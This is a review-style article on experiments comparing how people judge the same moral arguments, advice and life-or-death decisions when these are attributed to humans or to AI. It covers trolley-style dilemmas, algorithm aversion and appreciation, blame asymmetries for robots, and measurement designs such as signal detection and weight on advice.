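# How people judge identical moral reasoning from humans and from AI

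## What is being compared and how it is measured

People judge a moral argument partly by its content and partly by who they think is making it. Moral reasoning means the reasons given for judging an act right or wrong, not the judgment or the act itself. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text, now produce moral reasoning on request, and psychologists have begun to test whether readers hold it to the same standard as a person's. Earlier research, mostly on forecasts and other non-moral tasks, has found both algorithm aversion (preferring or trusting a human over an algorithm whose output is as good or better) and algorithm appreciation (giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm).

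In a typical experiment on moral reasoning, two readers see the same recommendation with the same reason, but one is told that the advisor is a trained human expert and the other that it is an AI. For example, poisonous gas is about to kill six hospital patients, and Helen can redirect it into another room, where it will kill one soldier. The advisor tells her to redirect it, because ethics requires attention to the greater good and one death has better consequences overall than six. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, used this case and a very similar argument.

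The second reader, who sees the AI label, may judge the argument more harshly, more leniently, or by a different standard. General harshness or leniency would affect anything with that label. A reader with a different standard expects different things from an AI and a person, and might, for instance, accept an AI that counts lives but object to a person who does the same. Two readers and one argument aren't enough to show which of these is happening. If the second reader gives the argument a 3 where the first gave it a 5, the cause could be general severity toward AI, a specific dislike of AIs that weigh lives, or an ordinary disagreement about gas and soldiers. Experimenters need many readers and several arguments, preferably some good and some bad.

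### Decisions, advice and the reasoning behind them

Experiments on this topic differ in what they keep the same between the human and the AI. In some, a person or machine makes a decision, and participants judge the act or whoever did it, often without seeing any argument. In others, the human or AI only gives advice, and someone else has to act on it. In a third group, participants read the reasons given for a decision or piece of advice and judge whether those reasons are good.

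A result on one measure may not hold for another. Someone can think that no machine should decide who dies in a hospital and still find a machine's reasons for such a decision sound. People can also welcome advice because it matches what they already thought, without noticing that the reasons for it are weak.

Researchers have a few ways to keep the reasoning apart from the conclusion. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed participants pairs of short passages about the same misdeed, one by a university student and one by the LLM GPT-4. In one pair, about a man who holds up a passerby to get drug money, both passages condemn the act. The student stresses the innocence of the victim and the robber's bad intentions, while GPT-4 cites the victim's right to safety and autonomy and the cycle of addiction that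 the money would feed. Since the verdict is the same, a preference for one passage has to come from the reasons or from how they are put. (Length could also play a part: GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324.)

Myers and Everett recorded each participant's own view of the dilemma before showing the advice. This let them compare trust in human and AI advisors among participants who agreed with the advice to the same degree. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) used a coarser measure. They asked participants separately whether they agreed with a yes-or-no judgment and with its written justification, then averaged the two answers. A participant who agrees with only one of the two scores 0.5, and the score doesn't show which one.

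### Real author, believed author and source label

The real author of a text is whoever wrote it, and the believed author is whoever the reader thinks wrote it. The source label is what the experimenter tells the reader about authorship, true or not. These often differ. Garcia and colleagues paid people for correctly guessing whether a human or an LLM had written each justification. The guesses were right 64% of the time in one set of texts and 71% in another, so people named the wrong author in about a third of guesses.

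Comparing readers' ratings by who they believe wrote a text cannot by itself show prejudice, because the rating may have shaped the belief. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures. Among the 9,152 who also judged their own favourite, respondents were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made when it was their favourite, holding the person and the picture fixed. People may enjoy a picture more when they think a person made it, or they may enjoy it first and infer that only a person could have made it. A sense of intention in the work might also raise both judgments, or people might want their two answers to be consistent. Chen and colleagues could not rule out any of these explanations. The same problem would arise with moral arguments if readers who find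 one wise tend to credit it to a human.

When labels are assigned at random, a reader's opinion of the text cannot influence which label they see. Age, politics and past experience with chatbots can differ between the groups only by chance, and statistics can estimate how large such differences are likely to be. An experiment on poetry that Chen and colleagues reanalysed includes both guessed and assigned authorship. Readers who had to guess the author rated the poems they thought were human work 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale. Among other readers, being told that named poets rather than an AI program had written the poems raised ratings by 0.81 points. Only the 0.81-point difference is evidence that information about the author changed what people thought of the poems. The 0.89-point difference may reflect the same effect, or readers may have assumed that the poems they liked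 were by humans, and we cannot tell which from the similar size of the two differences.

The most informative designs vary the real author and the label independently. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, took 50 pieces of relationship advice by people and 50 by GPT-4, and showed a random selection to each participant under a human label, an AI label or no label. The participants' mean ratings of overall quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, were these:

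| Real author | Human label | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| LLM | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

Each column compares the actual authors under one label, and the LLM scores 0.39 to 0.49 points higher. Each row compares labels on the same texts. Relative to the human label, the AI label lowers the score by 0.12 points for human advice and 0.22 for the LLM's. These label differences fell short of the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, so they may be noise. If the researchers had used only truthful labels, they would have seen the LLM ahead by 0.27 points, with no way to tell whether that was the whole advantage of its writing or a larger advantage partly cancelled by its label. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice, applies the same idea more compactly by randomly assigning participants to groups with correct labels, no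 labels or wrong labels.

Even when labels are assigned at random, participants may not notice them. Festor and colleagues dropped 288 of their 931 participants because they could not recall what the instructions had said about authorship. The remaining groups were quite unequal in size (218 with the human label, 268 with the AI label, 155 with none). Dropping people after random assignment can make the groups differ systematically, though it is hard to say whether that mattered here.

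The other problem is that a label usually gives more information than "human" or "AI". Myers and Everett described their human advisors as experts with extensive training. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, compared ChatGPT with Frederick Shields, a fictional person with a PhD in philosophy. If readers trust Shields more, they may be responding to the doctorate. The label "written by a human" avoids this, but readers then have to imagine what kind of person the writer is.

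### Why a group with no label matters

Suppose readers rate an argument 6 out of 10 when it is labeled human and 5 when it is labeled AI. An experiment with only these two groups can't show whether the AI label lowered the rating or the human label raised it. Telling these apart requires a third group that sees no label. If that group rates the argument 6, the AI label lowered the rating by a point. If it rates the argument 5, the AI label had no effect and the human label raised the rating by a point, which is human favoritism.

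Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, found a bonus for human work rather than a penalty on AI work in ratings of advertisements and campaign messages. People rated a human expert's text higher when they knew an expert had written it than when they were told nothing about authorship. Knowing that ChatGPT-4 had written a text did not change its rating. The difference matters for anyone who reviews only AI output, because only a penalty on AI work would affect their ratings.

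The no-label group is not a fully neutral baseline, because readers may guess who wrote the text. Aharoni and colleagues expected most of their participants to assume that unlabeled passages were written by humans unless something suggested otherwise. If so, having no label works much like a weak human label, and comparisons with this group will tend to understate human favoritism. Readers who suspect that polished text was written by AI would have the opposite effect. Zhang and Gosline partly addressed this problem by adding a group that knew humans and AI had both contributed to the texts, but not who had written which. That group gave no higher ratings than the group told nothing, so a general knowledge that the texts came from competent authors does not explain human favoritism.

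The labels "human" and "expert" can also have separate effects. Participants in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) rated the overall quality of the same AI-style advice about half a standard deviation higher when it was labeled "Expert" than when it had no label. That difference could well be due to the implied expertise rather than to the implied human source.

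### Five outcomes that can move apart

"Judging the AI more harshly" can mean at least five things, and experimenters measure them with different questions.

*Rated quality* concerns the text. Landes and colleagues asked how good or bad the advice was, on a 100-point scale.

*Trust* is a judgment about the author, including what the author might say next. A reader can think one argument is fine and still suspect that the author got it right by luck. Myers and Everett asked participants how trustworthy the advisor was and whether they expected to agree with the same advisor about a different moral problem.

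*Persuasion* is how far the advice moves the reader's own judgment, regardless of what the reader says about the advisor. Landes and colleagues had participants mark on a slider what should be done in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 when a stranger would pay $300. Some participants had read advice to keep the promise and others had read advice to break it, and the difference between the two groups' answers measured persuasion. That difference does not show whether readers found the reasons good or adopted the conclusion because the advisor recommended it (deference).

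*Detection of flaws* is whether the reader spots bad reasoning. Unlike the other four, it has a right answer, at least when the flaw is a recognised fallacy. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) showed readers comments containing such fallacies under randomly assigned source labels.

*Blame* concerns responsibility, but studies differ in whose responsibility they measure. Myers and Everett asked how much participants would blame someone who followed the advice, so they measured blame for the person who listens to an AI rather than the AI itself. Experiments on decisions usually ask about whoever made the decision.

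A label can affect some of these outcomes and not others. In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, participants rated the human advisor as more reliable than the LLM, and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic. The label had no detectable effect on how they rated the quality of the advice or on how much it persuaded them. The same experiment could therefore be reported as showing that people distrust AI moral advice or that they follow it as readily as human advice.

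### Telling a harsher reader from a more careful one

If readers reject more flawed arguments when those arguments are labelled as AI, they may be thinking harder, or they may be rejecting more arguments of every kind. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates these two explanations. It assumes that every argument gives the reader some impression of soundness, that the impressions from sound and flawed arguments form two overlapping bell curves, and that the reader accepts any argument whose impression is above a cut-off.

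Let H be the share of sound arguments the reader accepts and F the share of flawed arguments the reader accepts. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two curves and measures how well the reader tells sound reasoning from flawed. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant the reader is to accept an argument, whether sound or flawed. A positive value means the reader leans toward rejecting, a negative value means the reader leans toward accepting, and zero means neither. Psychologists use the same formulas in perception experiments, such as those in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, where participants report whether they saw something. Because z is infinite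 at 0 and 1, the share needs a small correction when a reader accepts every sound argument or no flawed one, typically by adding half a count to the relevant cell.

Take three invented readers, each of whom sees 100 sound arguments and 100 flawed ones.

| | Sound accepted | Flawed accepted | Flaws caught | Sound wrongly rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.59 | −0.55 |
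| Reader 2 | 65 | 42 | 58 | 35 | 0.59 | −0.09 |
| Reader 3 | 90 | 42 | 58 | 10 | 1.48 | −0.54 |

For Reader 1, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.60) is 0.253. The difference is 0.59, and minus half the sum is −0.55. Reader 2 catches 18 more flaws than Reader 1 but also wrongly rejects 15 more sound arguments. Their discrimination is the same, and Reader 2 gets 123 of the 200 arguments right against Reader 1's 120. Reader 3 catches as many flaws as Reader 2 but wrongly rejects only 10 sound arguments instead of 35, and gets 148 right.

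If an AI label made people like Reader 1 judge like Reader 2, they would be harsher on AI, whereas judging like Reader 3 would make them more careful but nearly as willing to accept arguments as before. An experiment with only flawed arguments could not distinguish these effects, because Readers 2 and 3 would get identical scores. Even d′ and c can hide a different standard if the experimenter pools every kind of argument. For example, a reader might be strict with an AI that counts lives and lenient with one that cites duties, and the two could average out. The experimenter therefore has to calculate d′ and c separately for each kind of argument.

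The method also needs an agreed correct answer, which exists for a hasty generalization but not for Helen's dilemma, because moral philosophers dispute whether "one death is better than six" is a good enough reason. That is presumably one reason why experiments on contested moral cases tend to measure trust, agreement or persuasion instead.

### Sacrificial dilemmas

Many of those contested cases are sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Researchers call choosing the sacrifice utilitarian, because it brings the best overall result even though it harms someone, and call refusing it non-utilitarian.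 Responses depend heavily on whether the death is a side effect of the rescue or the means to it. Among Myers and Everett's participants, 70.3% favoured the sacrifice in side-effect cases such as Helen's, and 42.3% did in means cases, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers will not find the people hiding with it. The labels describe answers and are a poor guide to the people who give them. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that ordinary people who choose the sacrifice mostly do so for commonsense moral reasons and lack essential features of a utilitarian outlook. Many researchers call the refusal deontological, meaning based on duties or rules, but Garcia and colleagues keep that word for judgments that rest on a principle, because a person who will not push the man may only be horrified at the thought of it.

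## Forecasting experiments on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Most early research on how people treat machine judgment concerned forecasts, which are easier to study than sacrificial dilemmas because events eventually show who was right. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that statistical formulas beat human judgment. A later review of 136 studies on health and behaviour found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Many people still preferred the human forecaster, and Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) investigated when and why in *Algorithm Aversion*.

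### Watching a model make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 2,367 participants. In three of them, participants played a business school admissions officer. They read real applicants' data, including test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted each student's rank among classmates on a score combining grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the first employer and later promotions. In the other two, participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population and the number of major airports. For each task the researchers had built a statistical model that used the same information.

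Four of the experiments randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group saw how the human's practice forecasts turned out, one saw how the model's did, one saw both, and one skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether the human's or the model's forecasts would determine their pay. In the first experiment, the forecasts were for ten new students, each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1, and participants had to choose either the model or themselves for all ten. The airline experiments paid for a single forecast, with $1 for the exact rank and 15 cents less for each rank of error. In the last experiment, participants chose between the model and an earlier participant.

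The model's forecasts were more accurate than the participants' in every experiment. They correlated with the students' actual results at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. In the airline task, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.69. The model was still far from perfect, and in the first experiment its forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own.

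In all four experiments, participants who had watched the model forecast were less likely to bet on it, and most bet on the human. Watching the human's mistakes, which were larger, did not significantly reduce bets on the human. The reported test statistics for people who had seen both forecasters and people who had not seen the model imply a correlation between seeing the model and rejecting it of about 0.38 in the first experiment and about 0.15 in the larger airline experiment.

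Of the 741 people who saw both forecasters, 610 saw the model do better. These 610 people were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, though the difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline experiment. Believing the model was worse doesn't fully explain this effect. In the larger airline experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Of these, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

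Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because people began by expecting far too much. Participants in the airline task who had not done the practice expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it placed 6. They expected to place about 17 themselves, and people placed about 2. Betting on a person instead of the model was still costly, because the model was more accurate. Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They may have expected a person to correct an error and the model to keep making it.

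In these experiments, the human and the model worked from the same data but produced different forecasts. The evidence of bias is that people abandoned the more accurate forecaster. To measure the effect of the source label alone, an experimenter has to give everyone the same forecast.

### The same number under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, did this with numerical advice. Participants made an estimate, saw the advice, and then made a second estimate. The researchers scored the change as weight on advice (WOA):

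WOA = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, reads advice of 163 pounds, and changes the guess to 152. The weight on advice is (152 − 143) / (163 − 143) = 9/20 = 0.45. If the second guess is 149, the weight is 6/20 = 0.30. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means the person adopted it completely. Logg and colleagues changed weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. The weight is undefined when the first guess equals the advice.

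The two scores in this example are the averages from Logg and colleagues' first experiment, in which 202 people judged such a photograph. Everyone received the advice "163 pounds", which was one pound off the correct answer. Participants gave this advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. Two further experiments had the same outcome.

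| Task | Participants | Human label | Algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Next chart position of pop songs | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much one person would like another as a date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Both labels were true, because the advice was an average of earlier participants' guesses and averaging is a simple algorithm. In the song experiment, participants who saw the human label were told that the number combined 275 people's forecasts, while the others were told only that an algorithm had estimated it. The human label gave participants more reason to trust the number, but those who saw it gave the number less weight. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the results of the dating experiment, the researchers on average expected the opposite result, with human advice getting 0.14 more weight.

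People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In another experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the human advice as the guess of one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's advice as based on the guesses of 314 people. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. Both weights were too low, especially the algorithm's. The most accurate weights would have been about 0.5 for a single stranger's guess, since averaging two guesses tends to cancel some of the error in each, and close to 1 for the combined guess of 314 people.

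Experts behaved differently. Logg and colleagues gave four questions to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often. One was the weight question, and the others were forecasts about Tesla's car deliveries, sanctions over a cyberattack and Britain's formal notice that it would leave the EU. The public again gave more weight to advice labeled as an algorithm's. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, which looks more like a general reluctance to take advice than a specific dislike of algorithms. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate with advice from people, but the professionals' were less accurate with advice from an algorithm, because they had mostly ignored it. The professionals were also older and almost all men, so expertise may not fully explain the difference between the groups.

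### Why the two results are compatible

In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, comparison groups who had not yet seen any results either preferred the model or were indifferent, as Logg and colleagues point out. The experiments therefore don't show that people dislike algorithms in general, though readers often cite them as evidence of this. Participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues never saw how accurate the algorithm had been, so those experiments tested people before aversion develops.

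The type of task can't explain much of the difference. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues, left out the practice forecasts, and asked 403 people whose estimate should determine their pay. They chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate in 88% of cases and over their own in 66%. Task type probably matters more for studies in other areas. For example, people have relied more on friends than on recommendation software for books, films and jokes, where no outside standard determines who is right.

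The drop from 88% to 66% has a different cause. Most people think their own judgment is better than a stranger's, so an experiment that sets the algorithm against the participant measures self-confidence as well as attitudes to machines. An all-or-nothing choice of advisor is also a cruder measure than weight on advice, which captures partial influence. Someone who moves 45% of the way toward an algorithm's number has taken it seriously, but might still bet on their own number if forced to pick one.

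Seeing an algorithm make mistakes is therefore the most likely reason for the opposite results, though it may not always turn people against the algorithm. Logg and colleagues cite experiments from the late 1990s on logic problems, in which people were more willing to accept an argument from an "expert system", a kind of computer program, than an identical argument from a person. They kept this preference even after seeing the program make mistakes. Because participants judged arguments rather than numbers, this result is closer to moral reasoning than any other in this literature.

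### What the meta-analyses add

Since then researchers have run hundreds of such comparisons, and several teams have combined the results in meta-analyses. The best known is *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, which covers 163 studies and more than 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan, Lu's business school. They propose that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than a human and the decision does not seem to need tailoring to the individual. "AI aversion occurs when either of these conditions is not met," Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI*. The theory fits the photograph task well, since estimating a stranger's weight requires accuracy but no personal tailoring. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* lists other possible influences the team tested, including whether the AI was a physical robot or only software,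 whether researchers measured behaviour or attitudes, and whether each participant saw both sources or one.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades of consumer research and found a mild average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). Responses to AI were about a fifth of a standard deviation less favourable than responses to humans. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who dealt with the AI would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who dealt with a human about 44% of the time. Responses varied widely with the field and with what researchers called the AI. Zehnle and colleagues also argue that resistance is changing quickly and is often an artifact of how researchers study it. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 results from over 119,000 people and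 likewise found that acceptance depends on the AI's capability, its role and how humanlike it is.

The average effect of −0.21 seems to be near zero more because strong effects in opposite directions offset each other than because many studies found no effect. It is therefore a poor estimate of the penalty to expect on an AI's moral argument. Evidence on stock forecasts alone is mixed. MIT Sloan gives them as a case where people readily turn to AI over human experts, while *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (Verdickt, 2024) reports that investors prefer human expertise for stock market predictions.

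### Preferring one advisor and following another

Studies of financial advice may disagree partly because some measure preferences and others measure decisions. Musso and Kappes (2023), at City, University of London, measured both. They asked participants which kind of advisor they preferred, then had them play an investment game for real money with advice from an AI or a human. One experiment had 138 people and 32 rounds, and the other had 578 people and 26 rounds. Musso's *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* reports that participants used the two kinds of advice to a similar degree, whatever their preference.

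In three paid experiments with 1,176 people, Merkle (2025, *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*) found that participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional. But when participants could choose an advisor, most chose the professional.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when participants learned that it belonged to a bank with an interest in the sale. Human advisors paid to persuade had a smaller effect. However, the chatbot and the humans wrote their own messages, so the chatbot may have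 been more influential because of what it wrote rather than how people feel about AI.

By contrast, a meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* found that people considered AI advice as valid as human advice when they only evaluated it, but preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it. It also found that people were more open to AI when the stakes were low or the matter felt remote. An investment game with small payments is probably such a case, so people may not follow an AI as readily when deciding about their savings or a dying relative.

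### Moral judgments usually have no outcome to score

A forecast about a student or an airline can be checked against what happened. Suppose that Helen, in the hospital case, follows the AI's advice and redirects the gas. The soldier dies and the six patients live, as the AI predicted. People who thought the advice was wrong still think so, because the outcome doesn't show whether the advice was morally right.

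In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, aversion arose because participants lost confidence in the model when they saw its number next to the true one. Someone who reads an AI's moral argument has no true answer to compare it with, only their own opinion or other people's, and may take a disagreement for a mistake. They could then become averse to an advisor that has made no errors, or never become averse to one that reasons badly but agrees with them.

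A preference for human or machine judgment is harder to call irrational when the judgments are moral than when they are forecasts. Meehl and his successors could show that algorithms produced better forecasts. Nobody has a comparable record of correct moral verdicts, so people who reject a machine's moral decisions might be biased or might have a sound objection to machines making them. Researchers can still measure weight on advice by using a slider to record how far moral advice moves someone, but the rule that a stranger's guess deserves a weight of 0.5 assumes a true value around which both guesses err.

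Some claims within a moral argument can still be scored for accuracy. For example, "Six people will die if the gas stays where it is" is a forecast, so an experimenter could test whether readers doubt it more when it comes from an AI than from a person with the same record of accuracy.

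## The same moral decision made by a person or a machine

Researchers studying moral decisions can write versions of a story that differ only in who decides. For example, the same patient dies in the same operation, whether a doctor or a computer ordered it. Bigman and Gray (2018) used this method in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* to study decisions about driving, parole, surgery and missile strikes.

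### Who may decide

In the surgery story, a car has hit a child and damaged his spinal cord. An operation could save him from paralysis but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents in time. Half the participants read that Dr. Jones decides to operate, and the other half read that a computer system called HealthComp does. In the missile story, a colonel or a computer fires at a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb of Baghdad. The driving and parole stories name who will make the decisions but don't describe a particular one.

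Participants then rated three statements from 1 to 5: that it was appropriate for this person or machine to make such decisions, that this person or machine should be the one to make them, and that someone should forbid this person or machine from doing so (scored in reverse). Bigman and Gray averaged the three ratings and called the result "permissibility".

| Decision | Outcome | Human | Machine |
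|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices in a car | None given | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | None given | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Surgery | Child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Surgery | Child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Missile strike | Four children die, terrorist escapes | 2.97 | 1.69 |

Each row comes from a separate experiment with about 240 people from the United States and Canada. The gaps for driving and parole are about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large by the standards of psychology, and those for surgery are 0.8 and 0.6. The gap remained even when the outcome was good. In a further experiment with 485 people, some participants read that the missile killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders. Participants found both deciders more acceptable when the missile succeeded, but across the two outcomes the colonel still scored 3.53 and the computer 1.90.

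These ratings are about who should have the authority to decide, so they do not show that participants thought operating on Jason was a worse choice when HealthComp made it. Participants may also have favored humans partly out of familiarity, since people already drive cars and sit on parole boards. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that the aversion might not be specific to morality, because their experiments included no non-moral decisions.

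People's judgments also depend on what the machine decides. The article *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports that people accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but reject the same decision from a machine. However, they accept a nurse's decision to disobey an order that would violate the patient's autonomy, whether the nurse is a human or a machine. Bigman and Gray may have picked the kind of case in which aversion is strongest, because in both of their stories with a definite decision, the machine does something drastic to someone who has not agreed to it.

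Participants were more willing to involve the computer as an adviser. When 100 people chose who should decide about Jason, 4 chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr. Jones, and 64 chose Dr. Jones with a recommendation from HealthComp. A higher success rate also made HealthComp more acceptable, but only when participants compared it directly with the doctor. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose HealthComp over the doctor, and 72% did when HealthComp's rate was 95%. Other participants rated only one decider, after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. They rated HealthComp 2.63 with a 95% success rate and Dr. Jones 2.94 with a 75% rate. That difference just missed statistical significance, but it gives no sign that participants found the more successful computer more acceptable than an average doctor.

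### Machines as incomplete minds

Bigman and Gray explain people's aversion to machines making moral decisions by mind perception, the extent to which people attribute a mind to something. Psychologists divide it into agency, the capacity to think and plan, and experience, the capacity to feel. In the parole study, participants rated the human committee at 3.88 for agency and 3.70 for experience on a five-point scale. They rated the computer at 2.73 and 1.20, so they thought it could think to some extent but feel almost nothing.

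The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the permissibility gap these ratings could account for. In the experiments on single outcomes in surgery and war, the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. In the parole experiment and the larger missile experiment, part of the gap remained. This evidence is limited because the researchers randomly assigned the decider but not the participants' opinion of its mind. Someone who hates the idea of a computer granting parole may rate it as less intelligent for that reason.

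Bigman and Gray tested the role of perceived mind more directly. They had 240 people listen to a recording of HealthComp, which either described its emotions in an expressive voice or described itself as emotionless in a flat one. The expressive version raised ratings of experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but ratings of permissibility hardly changed (2.43 against 2.29). Bigman and Gray suspect that the emotional machine also unnerved people, and that this cancelled any benefit. A University of Helsinki study, described in Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception*, gives some independent support for this idea. People rated moral decisions by humanoid robots as less ethical than the same decisions by a human or a traditional-looking robot.

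The evidence that perceived mind matters was stronger when the decider was human. Participants rated a colonel's missile decision as more permissible when the story described the colonel as high rather than low in agency (3.27 against 2.71) or in experience (3.24 against 2.76). Perceived mind therefore seems to affect whom people allow to make moral decisions, but it is less clear that people would accept a machine if it seemed to have more of a mind.

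### Blame for acting and for holding back

Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and their colleagues have asked instead how much blame the decider deserves afterwards. In their main story, a repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine sees a train with failed brakes carrying four miners toward a wall. Switching the train to a side rail would save them but kill a miner working there. Participants say whether the switch is morally permissible, learn what the repairman or robot did, and rate the decider's blame on a slider.

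*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to compare how people judge a human and a robot facing the same moral decision, with 316 people in two experiments. Malle and colleagues reported that people expected a robot more strongly than a human to sacrifice one miner to save others, and blamed the robot more for not doing so. People blamed humans more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, even though they generally considered the sacrifice permissible.

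The difference in expectations has not held up well. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reanalysed data from 127 participants in the 2015 work and found that 73.5% would permit the robot to throw the switch and 65.4% would permit the human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In later American replications, people applied indistinguishable norms to both. Japanese participants were more permissive toward the robot (64.7%) than toward the human (54.8%). The pattern was the same in a second version of the story, in which opening a chute stops the train but drops a worker onto the tracks. In that version, 50.6% of Japanese participants permitted the robot to act and 39.7% permitted the human, while Americans again treated the two alike.

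The difference in blame has held up better. These are the average ratings from the two experiments by Komatsu and colleagues, where higher numbers mean more blame:

| Story and participants | Decision | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, Japan | Sacrifices one | 38.3 | 36.3 |
| Switch, Japan | Holds back | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Chute, Japan and US | Sacrifices one | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Chute, Japan and US | Holds back | 14.3 | 23.7 |

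People blamed humans and robots about equally for making the sacrifice, but blamed robots about 8 or 9 points more than humans for not making it. This difference was modest, and among the Americans in the chute experiment it was not significant on its own. It was much clearer among participants who had just said that opening the chute was permissible and then learned that nobody had opened it. In both countries, they blamed the robot nearly 17 points more than the human.

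People blamed the robots in the table more for acting than for failing to act. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) had reported the opposite. *I Need Your Advice…* (2021) reports that even in the 2016 work, that pattern was limited to mechanical-looking robots, and that people blamed humanoid robots and AIs without a body more for acting, just as they did humans. This distinction matters when applying the findings to chatbots, which have no body.

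The largest test so far is *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (2025), in which Malle, Scheutz and colleagues brought together 13 studies. They conclude that people hold humans and robots to broadly similar norms, and that the one robust difference is that people blame robots more than humans for not sacrificing one person to save several.

These comparisons are harder to interpret because many participants refuse to judge a robot morally, writing that it has no moral compass or only follows its program. In the chute experiment, Komatsu and colleagues removed these people, who made up 25.1% of the Americans and 18.7% of the Japanese who had read about a robot. Nobody in the human groups could be removed for the same reason. The results therefore compare people in general judging a human with only those willing to judge a robot, and the two groups may differ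 in other ways.

Not all studies find the asymmetry. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies of autonomous machines in which blame depended on whether the agent had violated a norm, not on whether it was human. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes how participants responded to a sea-rescue story. They condemned a robot for saving the larger number, two drunk people who had caused the accident, instead of one innocent victim, but accepted either choice from a human lifeguard.

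### A less moral choice that is no less permissible

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, replaced the robot with "an artificial intelligence program" and the repairman with a railway worker. In their first experiment, 195 undergraduates read the standard trolley case and rated the behaviour on four 100-point scales. They rated the AI's behaviour as less moral than the human's (53.1 against 61.7) and blamed the AI more (44.0 against 31.6). It made no difference whether or not the agent had diverted the trolley. The students did not consider the AI's behaviour less permissible or more wrong than the human's.

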